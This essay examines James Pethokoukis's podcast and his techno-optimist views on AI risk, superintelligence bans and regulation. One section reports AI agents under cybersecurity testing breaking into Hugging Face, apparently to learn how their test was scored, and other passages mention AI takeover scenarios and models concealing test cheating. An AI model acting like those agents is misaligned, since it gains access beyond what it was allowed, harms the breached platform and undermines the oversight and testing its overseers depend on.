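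In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, published in May 2025, Pethokoukis argued that the United States should already be talking with China about what happens after AGI arrives. He drew on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb and James Schlesinger's work at RAND on Soviet strategy, and concluded that two governments can both understand that war would be a catastrophe and still badly misread each other. He rejected a pause in AI development.

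In a February 2025 interview with Pethokoukis, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI agents basic legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue. He argued that people and AI otherwise each have a reason to strike first, because neither can rely on the other's promises. The rights would allow them to trade, he said, and both could gain more from years of trade than from one attack. The proposal works best while people still have something the AI wants, since a system that could make everything more cheaply for itself would lose little by ending the trade.

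### Managing the risk

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, was less gloomy. In a September 2025 Faster, Please! interview, Pethokoukis suggested to him that many people had begun to think superintelligence was further away. Brundage thought the range of opinion had narrowed. Several years earlier, the common view was that AGI was decades away, but now people mostly disagreed about whether it would take a few years or about ten. Even the well-known skeptics Gary Marcus and François Chollet were talking about very capable AI in five or ten years.

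Brundage thinks it is a mistake to choose between "doomers" and "boomers", because governments are neglecting both cheap safety measures and valuable uses of AI. In economists' terms, they are not on the Pareto frontier, where getting more of one thing means giving up some of another. Better cyber defenses for power and water systems, for example, would reduce harm from AI-assisted attacks without slowing medical research. He also wants outside experts to audit the leading labs, and he worries about governments stumbling into an AGI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

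This is the most practical of the worried guests' arguments and the easiest to fit with the rest of the show. It gives less guidance on what governments should do once they have taken all the easy measures. If serious danger remained, they would still have to choose between safety and speed.

In January 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Pethokoukis that he still put the total risk this century at about one in six, but that more of it now came from AI. He thought the climate outlook had improved, because scientists could now rule out the two worst emissions paths and the highest estimates of how much the planet would warm in response. He also said that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that institutions had muddled through the pandemic without learning the right lessons.

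Ord earlier estimated existential risk at roughly 17 percent, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. The paper on the economics of AI apocalypse cites these figures but describes the total as the chance of extinction. Existential risk also includes a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow.

These estimates are judgments. Ord can revise the climate estimate when physicists learn more about warming, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. The comparison still helps people consider AI alongside other dangers, including some that AI might reduce.

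### How much risk is worth taking?

In the paper, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of transformative AI. As Pethokoukis reported, their answer is less than one in a hundred thousand if people are as cautious about risk as research suggests. They find that even if people are much less cautious, society should be willing to give up over 90 percent of its consumption to remove the danger.

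A simple calculation helps explain why the answer can be so low. Suppose AI would make life 50 percent better if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Someone who cared only about the average result would accept a risk of up to one in three, since two-thirds of 1.5 is 1. But people who already have enough may gain little from being far richer. If AI made life only 10 percent better, the limit would fall to about one in eleven. In this calculation, it would fall to one in a hundred thousand only if AI made life just a thousandth of a percent better.

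Pethokoukis complained that small changes in unprovable assumptions produce different recommendations, and the example supports him. But Miller's 90 percent would be far too much risk under any of these assumptions, and Ord's 10 points would be close to the limit in the less generous case.

In June 2024, Pethokoukis turned to the other side of this calculation and interviewed Nick Bostrom about life in an AI utopia. This was ten years after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made him one of the best-known people warning about AI. His 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, is about what people would do with themselves if everything went well. Losing paid work is the easier problem, because people could spend their time on sport, hobbies or raising children. The harder problem is what to do if machines are better at those too, or if a pill can deliver the benefits of exercise. People would have less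 reason to risk catastrophe for enormous wealth if life then felt pointless, and more reason to risk it for much longer and healthier lives.

Chad Jones makes a similar exception for longer lives, but otherwise thinks cautious societies should be wary of developing AI quickly. He has estimated that governments should spend at least 1 percent of economic output on AI safety each year, and ideally perhaps 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending in 2020 at $50 million. Pethokoukis doubts anyone will spend trillions or stop development, but he thinks a large federal safety research program might be justified.

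Pethokoukis also argues that going slowly has its own dangers. *AI acceleration* (*Faster, Please!*, January 2025) discusses a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on how faster growth could make extinction less likely, since richer societies can spend more on safety and faster progress can shorten a dangerous period.

Suppose such a period carries a 1 percent risk each year. Over 50 years the total risk is about 40 percent. If faster progress ends the period in 25 years, the total falls to about 22 percent. This argument works well for dangers that are present every year, such as nuclear war or natural pandemics. But if each new step in technology brings the danger, taking the steps twice as fast doubles the yearly risk to 2 percent, and the total stays at about 40 percent. Losing control of a new AI system sounds more like this second kind of danger. Aschenbrenner himself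 has warned against racing through an intelligence explosion under pressure from international competition.

### Fear and science fiction

By 2026 Pethokoukis was paying more attention to how fear of AI affects people. In February he interviewed Dorian Lynskey about his book *Everything Must Go*. The introduction listed ways people have imagined the world ending, including war, disease and divine judgment, and more recently the atomic bomb, climate change and AI. The two men discussed whether frightening people makes them act or paralyzes them, and what hope can do instead.

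Many prophecies of the end of the world have failed, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who sounds certain about it. Those failures are weaker evidence that the world can't end, because no one would survive to record a correct prophecy. The atomic bomb also shows that an old kind of fear can have a new and real cause.

In September 2025 Pethokoukis wrote about one way fear might lead to paralysis, based on another paper by Growiec and Prettner. People who expect a catastrophe have less reason to invest in the future. Someone who believes a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of killing them each year expects a 74 percent chance of being alive to enjoy a benefit 30 years away. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, that falls to 21 percent. This could explain why frightened people neglect railways or basic research. Unless they think nothing will help, it explains a neglect of AI safety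 less well, because work that reduces the danger is worth more when the danger is greater.

Pethokoukis has less patience with detailed stories of AI takeover. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) criticized AI 2040, a follow-up to the AI 2027 scenario from a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In one ending of AI 2027, a superintelligence kills everyone with a bioweapon. Pethokoukis found AI 2040's economic argument weak even for readers who accept its claims about the technology, and suggested that one plainly absurd premise is enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd. He adapted this rule from courtrooms, where a jury may ignore a witness who has lied about something important. The rule is too harsh for forecasts, because a bad premise can ruin one story about how people lose control of AI without making the other ways it could happen less likely.

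Pethokoukis discusses fear of AI most fully in a newsletter essay from 6 October, *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), which argues that AI doomers have taken their script from Frank Herbert's *Dune*. In the novels' backstory, humans revolt against thinking machines and the men who used them to dominate everyone else, and the survivors ban building any machine like a human mind. Pethokoukis finds echoes of this in a magazine call for "jihad" against AI and in a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. The most disturbing case is a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. He had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after the revolt in *Dune*. A September Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans think AI could one day destroy humanity.

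Pethokoukis prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which the scholar Hari Seldon uses a mathematical science of mass behavior to predict a series of crises during the fall of a galactic empire. Each crisis looks as if it could be the last, but deeper forces are already leading toward recovery, and the greater danger is that frightened people will act rashly. Pethokoukis thinks the United States is in a similar crisis after two decades of slow growth, which he also blames for populism. He fears that panic would lead the country to reject AI, which could speed up the economy even if it never surpasses human intelligence.

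That is a reasonable warning about the downsides of stopping, but *Foundation* is an awkward choice for it. Seldon's followers can be patient because he has done the calculations, and nobody has done them for AI. His plan also fails in the second book, when the Foundation is conquered by the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions. Seldon's mathematics couldn't predict him because it applied only to crowds of ordinary humans. Doomers could use the Mule as a good example of why past trends might not apply to a new kind of mind.

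### The attack on Hugging Face

There is now some evidence from real systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to do this mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

Miller could call this instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents sought access and information because these might help with the test. The attack also makes Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals hard to defend. The agents may not have wanted anything the way a person does, but they took many steps toward a result and worked around limits people had set.

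Someone who agrees with Pethokoukis could answer that the agents were trying to learn about a test, not planning to rule anybody, and that people found out what had happened and can now build stronger barriers. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer in much the same way, by learning from accidents. In October, three months after the attack, Pethokoukis still advised holding steady. But learning from accidents works only while people can survive them and notice them in time. The attack shows that people could catch these agents, but this offers limited reassurance about more capable ones.

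Experts disagree widely about the chance of AI doom. In the estimates Pethokoukis reprinted in 2025, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, put it at about 50 percent, while other experts ranged from zero to almost 100. With a spread that wide, no single expert's estimate should change many minds. Researchers could learn more from experiments, such as testing whether models trained not to cheat on tests actually stop cheating or just get better at hiding it.

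## AI regulation and the show's place among techno-optimists

Pethokoukis gave his view of AI regulation most directly as a guest on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast* (2024). He said his instinct was to copy the 1990s, when Washington saw that the internet was still developing and let it develop. He would look first to existing laws and think very hard about specific uses of AI before adding rules. Some guests on his own podcast have made a more detailed case for waiting to regulate.

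### The case against early rules

In *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI* (May 2024), Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pethokoukis that 738 AI bills were pending in the United States, about 111 of them in Congress. Even so, he thought the debate had improved since the year before, when senators had welcomed calls to license AI systems and create new national and international regulators. A bipartisan Senate group had since set those ideas aside, backed about $30 billion in spending and left most of the details to committees.

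Thierer attributed the change partly to weariness with talk of extinction and partly to fear of China and other rivals. He said that two months after Meta released its open model Llama, the government of the United Arab Emirates released a model two and a half times larger. The example shows how fast a rich government can train a big model, though size is a poor guide to quality. Pethokoukis asked how Washington would have reacted if a Chinese company had released ChatGPT first. He thought it would have been a bigger shock than Sputnik, and that nobody would have talked about job losses or *The Terminator*.

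Thierer's argument depends mostly on the "pacing problem", the lawyers' term for technology changing faster than law. He considers this a benefit because it gives a new technology time to prove itself. Meanwhile, the agencies that oversee medicines, aircraft and cars can already deal with AI in those products. He also likes the voluntary risk guidelines that the Commerce Department's standards agency writes with companies and outside groups. But he opposes bills that would make such guidelines enforceable, because he thinks the bills would indirectly introduce general AI regulation.

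State laws worried Thierer most. Colorado had just passed the first major state AI law, and New York alone was considering about 80 bills. A company that sells one AI product nationwide would have to meet the strictest state's rules everywhere or build different versions for different states. Thierer wanted Congress to override the states, or at least impose a moratorium while everyone learned more, like the one it placed on internet taxes in 1998. But he was also counting on Congress being too dysfunctional to pass bad AI laws, which would make it unlikely to pass good ones too. He admitted that his plan probably had no chance.

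Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, appeared on the podcast in November 2024. He and Pethokoukis discussed President Biden's executive order on AI, state laws and the idea of a government project to build AGI. Such a project is an awkward idea for people who want both faster AI and free markets, because it could speed up AI but would put the government in charge. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Chilson reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for stopping superintelligence. He rejected its proposal, saying it would in effect ban promising AI research.

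### What happened to the 2024 policies

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had already passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it. In the R Street Institute's *AI Policy and Innovation*, Thierer called this probably one of the five most important moments in digital technology policy. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI law before it took effect.

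Thierer's national rule has been much harder to get. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump then turned to a "One Rule" executive order against state AI laws, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) podcast *White House Greenlights H200 Exports, DOE Unveils Genesis Mission*. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so a lasting national rule still needs Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft by June 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*. Anthropic's Mythos model inspired the order in that title, which covers AI innovation and security, so even an administration hostile to Biden's approach decided that one company's model called for a federal response.

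No crash program to build AGI has followed. The closest is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to use AI in science. CSIS compared its ambition and funding with those of the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

### Guests who see a place for rules

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, discussed AGI and government with Pethokoukis in August 2024. He later spoke in a personal capacity in Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, explaining why he thinks AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, has gone better than expected. He also discussed a world in which AI agents constantly bargain on people's behalf.

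The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining is cheap enough. Suppose a builder would gain $800 by working through one night and the noise would cost the neighbors $500 in total. A payment between those amounts would leave everyone better off, but negotiating with forty households could easily use up the $300 net gain. AI agents might negotiate for very little money, and the city could then relax its general ban on night work. Somebody must still enforce the deals and decide who has the right to quiet. The method also doesn't help with the largest AI risks, because a developer can't compensate people for a disaster that kills everyone.

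In September 2024 Pethokoukis asked the economist Noah Smith whether "people like me" worry too much about regulation. Smith said he wasn't an expert on that. He doubted that rules would block AI completely, though he said he would never underestimate Europe's ability to block a new technology. On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith says he thinks it makes sense to consider rules that reduce the chance of someone using AI to cause a catastrophe, but warns that it is hard to know which rules would help before any harm has happened, and that rules can easily slow progress.

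Smith also suggested that European countries set more of their own AI rules, so that Greece could copy whatever worked in Sweden. This is a decent argument against Thierer's moratorium. If the purpose of waiting is to learn, Congress would learn more by letting the fifty states try different laws, though companies would have to pay to comply with them.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, appeared on the podcast in March 2026. In *The Age of AI, an update*, he and Pethokoukis discussed audits of AI companies and whether the risk of the government nationalizing them is growing. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, because he wants a problem to take shape before lawmakers regulate it. He also praised the White House's proposal for a national AI law and said he would be happy to see its principles become law.

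Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he prefers rules for whole companies to rules for individual models. One advantage is that company rules stay useful longer. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a law that covers only models above a certain amount of computing power will soon miss models as capable as the ones it was written for. Ball also wants several imperfect defenses against people who would use AI to make biological weapons. If three checks each stopped 80 percent of attempts and failed independently, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed. But the checks may not fail independently, because a trick that beats one may beat the others.

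Audits fit this approach because an outsider can test whether a company keeps its safety promises without the government writing detailed technical rules. They work less well if the company chooses and pays the auditor, or if good auditors are scarce. Pethokoukis returned to the difficulty of checking AI in a September 2026 episode with the economist Christian Catalini, *Why Verification Is AI's Real Bottleneck*.

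Nationalization would create a different problem, because if one government office decided what to build, a researcher whose idea it rejected would have no rival company to approach. Carl Benedikt Frey made the same criticism of Soviet planning. By June 2026, CSIS was discussing proposals for the government to buy shares in American AI companies. Even a small stake, far short of full control, would give the government a financial reason to go easy on companies it regulates.

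### The dispute over banning superintelligence

Pethokoukis made his sharpest statement on AI policy on 21 September 2026, when he objected to calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026). He attributed the calls to people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. He considered the calls inevitable, but it bothered him that they had found support in a movement that otherwise wants to build more and faster.

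The best-known American campaigners for a ban come from the progressive left. On 3 September, after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). It would ban superintelligence and pause work on cutting-edge models until a new agency could monitor them. Sanders said companies were "losing control of the technology they are developing". Casar said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". They unveiled the bill on 23 September. The case for it was that a few technology executives shouldn't "write their own rules" for something that could decide humanity's future (Common Dreams, 2026, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

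On the same day, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a similar bill from Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

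Pethokoukis's objection may explain why some people are drawn to a ban, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also doesn't apply to everyone who fears superintelligence. James Miller, for example, likes markets and most new technology.

The main disagreement is over whether delay would do more harm than an irreversible mistake. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year without it would mean 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. On these numbers, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 1,300. A century-long ban would mean 600 million more deaths, so it would have to lower that chance by more than 7.5 percentage points.

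Someone who accepts Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 10 percent risk from AI could therefore support even the century-long ban, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should reject it but might still want a pause of several years. The case for delay would be stronger if it counted future generations and weaker if it counted AI's other benefits, and it fails if the delay doesn't make anyone safer. Pethokoukis expects China to keep developing AI, in which case Americans could give up the benefits and face much the same danger.

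He has a harder time arguing against a narrow ban. In his October essay on *Dune* and *Foundation*, he argued that AI could speed up the economy even if it never surpassed human intelligence. If so, a law that stopped only superintelligence would still allow many of the gains he wants. The Sanders and Casar bill is broader, because it also pauses other advanced models, and any ban needs a test for when a system has become too capable. But these are objections to a ban's details, so someone could accept them and still want a better ban.

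In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence. AI's recent results in mathematics make that a less safe assumption.

### Ezra Klein's objection

Klein, who shares much of Pethokoukis's frustration with how hard it is to build in America, thinks a hands-off policy could backfire. He told Pethokoukis that people who want to leave AI unregulated are "the real decelerationists" because, in his view, something terrible would happen, the public would stop trusting the companies, and Congress would respond with harsh rules. He had noticed in his reporting that lawmakers were more relaxed about AI because the heads of the leading labs seemed worried about it.

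Pethokoukis answered that he had little confidence in anyone's ability to write good rules so early, or to repair bad ones later. He cited the National Environmental Policy Act, saying its problems became obvious soon after it passed but Congress left them in place for half a century. Klein, drawing a different lesson from the same period, said accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had frightened people into regulating nuclear power so heavily that they nearly choked the industry, and that telling them not to be afraid wouldn't have prevented that reaction.

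When Klein asked how to avoid a repeat with AI, Pethokoukis put his hope in growth, saying it makes people more confident and more willing to take risks. Klein replied that the environmental laws of the 1970s came after a long boom. This was a good reply, because Pethokoukis had just said that richer countries tend to care more about the downsides of growth. He was left hoping that voters had learned from fifty years of excessive caution. The events of September 2026 support Klein's view, since the proposed American ban followed a series of cyberattacks. However, Congress considered licensing AI in 2023 without much of an accident to prompt it.

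They also disagreed about steering AI toward particular uses. Klein suggested limits on AI in personalized advertising, or $3 billion prizes for scientific results that anyone could then use. Pethokoukis replied that advertising revenue was funding much of the AI research that might produce those results. A prize would avoid this objection because it rewards a discovery without cutting off any company's income or restricting how researchers work.

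### Andreessen, Postrel and Crawford

Marc Andreessen came on the show in November 2023, weeks after publishing *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Pethokoukis later told Smith that when he asked Andreessen how optimistic he was, Andreessen said, "I'm not sure I'm an optimist at all". Andreessen thought it most reasonable to expect the future to resemble the past, with the same trouble building things in the physical world. This is consistent with the manifesto, because a person can believe that technology would greatly improve life and also expect governments to get in its way. Smith was more hopeful, and pointed to mRNA vaccines, weight-loss drugs and cheap batteries, which few people had expected.

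Pethokoukis shares the manifesto's faith in markets and growth but is much less combative about risk. The manifesto lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas it opposes, and argues that slowing AI will cost lives. Pethokoukis also worries about the harm delay could do, but he invites people such as Ord and Miller to explain their fears at length, and has said a large federal program of AI safety research might be justified. He is also friendlier to government, and told Klein that the United States should spend more on research and that he would like to try expanding the DARPA model, in which the military research agency gives managers a few years to pursue risky projects.

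This also separates the show from effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The manifesto names the movement's pseudonymous founder among its "patron saints". The founder's 2022 statement of principles disclaimed any particular allegiance to biological life, so a future in which machines replaced people could count as success. Pethokoukis wants AI because it might cure diseases, raise incomes and preserve a liberal society, and by that standard a future without people would be a failure.

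Virginia Postrel, another of the manifesto's patron saints, appeared on the podcast in January 2025. She distinguishes dynamists, who trust decentralized trial and error to produce progress, from technocrats, who want experts to direct it from above. Pethokoukis is mostly a dynamist. When Klein asked him to choose five technologies for the government to push, he resisted because he didn't want officials to lock the country into one path. He eventually named nuclear fusion, and then energy in general, because AI data centers need so much power. He seems comfortable with technocrats paying for research as long as they don't choose a single winner.

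Trial and error is also the hardest part of the superintelligence dispute for a dynamist. It works well for restaurants or batteries because a failed experiment hurts relatively few people and everyone else can learn from it. But nobody could try again after an experiment that killed everyone. A dynamist can respond that a central authority might make the same fatal mistake, and that many competing labs are more likely to find a safe method. But if any one lab's error would be fatal, adding labs also adds chances to make it.

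Pethokoukis asked Jason Crawford, an early guest who writes about the history of progress, whether safety was a blind spot for the progress community. In his essays, Crawford treats safety as one of the things progress produces. On that view, safety research is part of pursuing faster progress, and a progress movement that left it to the pessimists would neglect part of its own subject.

### Reach and criticism

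There is little public evidence of how many people listen to the show. One chart record puts it at number 84 among technology podcasts on Apple's British service on 1 October 2024 and shows no recent ranking on Spotify. Pethokoukis has a larger audience elsewhere, as a CNBC contributor and occasional guest on other podcasts. His ideas have also reached Congress at least once. Thierer told Pethokoukis that he had borrowed the "Sputnik moment" line from him when testifying to the House Oversight Committee in 2024.

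Published criticism of the podcast itself is also scarce. Reviewers have focused on *The Conservative Futurist*, and critics on the left have criticized the wider movement. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* objects to the abundance movement's links with the AI industry. Its main example is Cheri Bustos, a former lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle who started a centrist political group and quickly aligned it with the abundance agenda. Such ties are a good reason to ask who pays for a policy campaign, but they don't show that its arguments about housing or AI are wrong. The Bustos case also doesn't involve Pethokoukis.

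A more troubling criticism for the show comes from Ball, one of its guests. He told Wiblin that he isn't reassured when techno-optimists say AI will simply make people more productive. He worries that AI could leave people with little role in the economy even as output grows rapidly, and he finds it "very troubling" that nobody has described an attractive and stable society after superintelligence.
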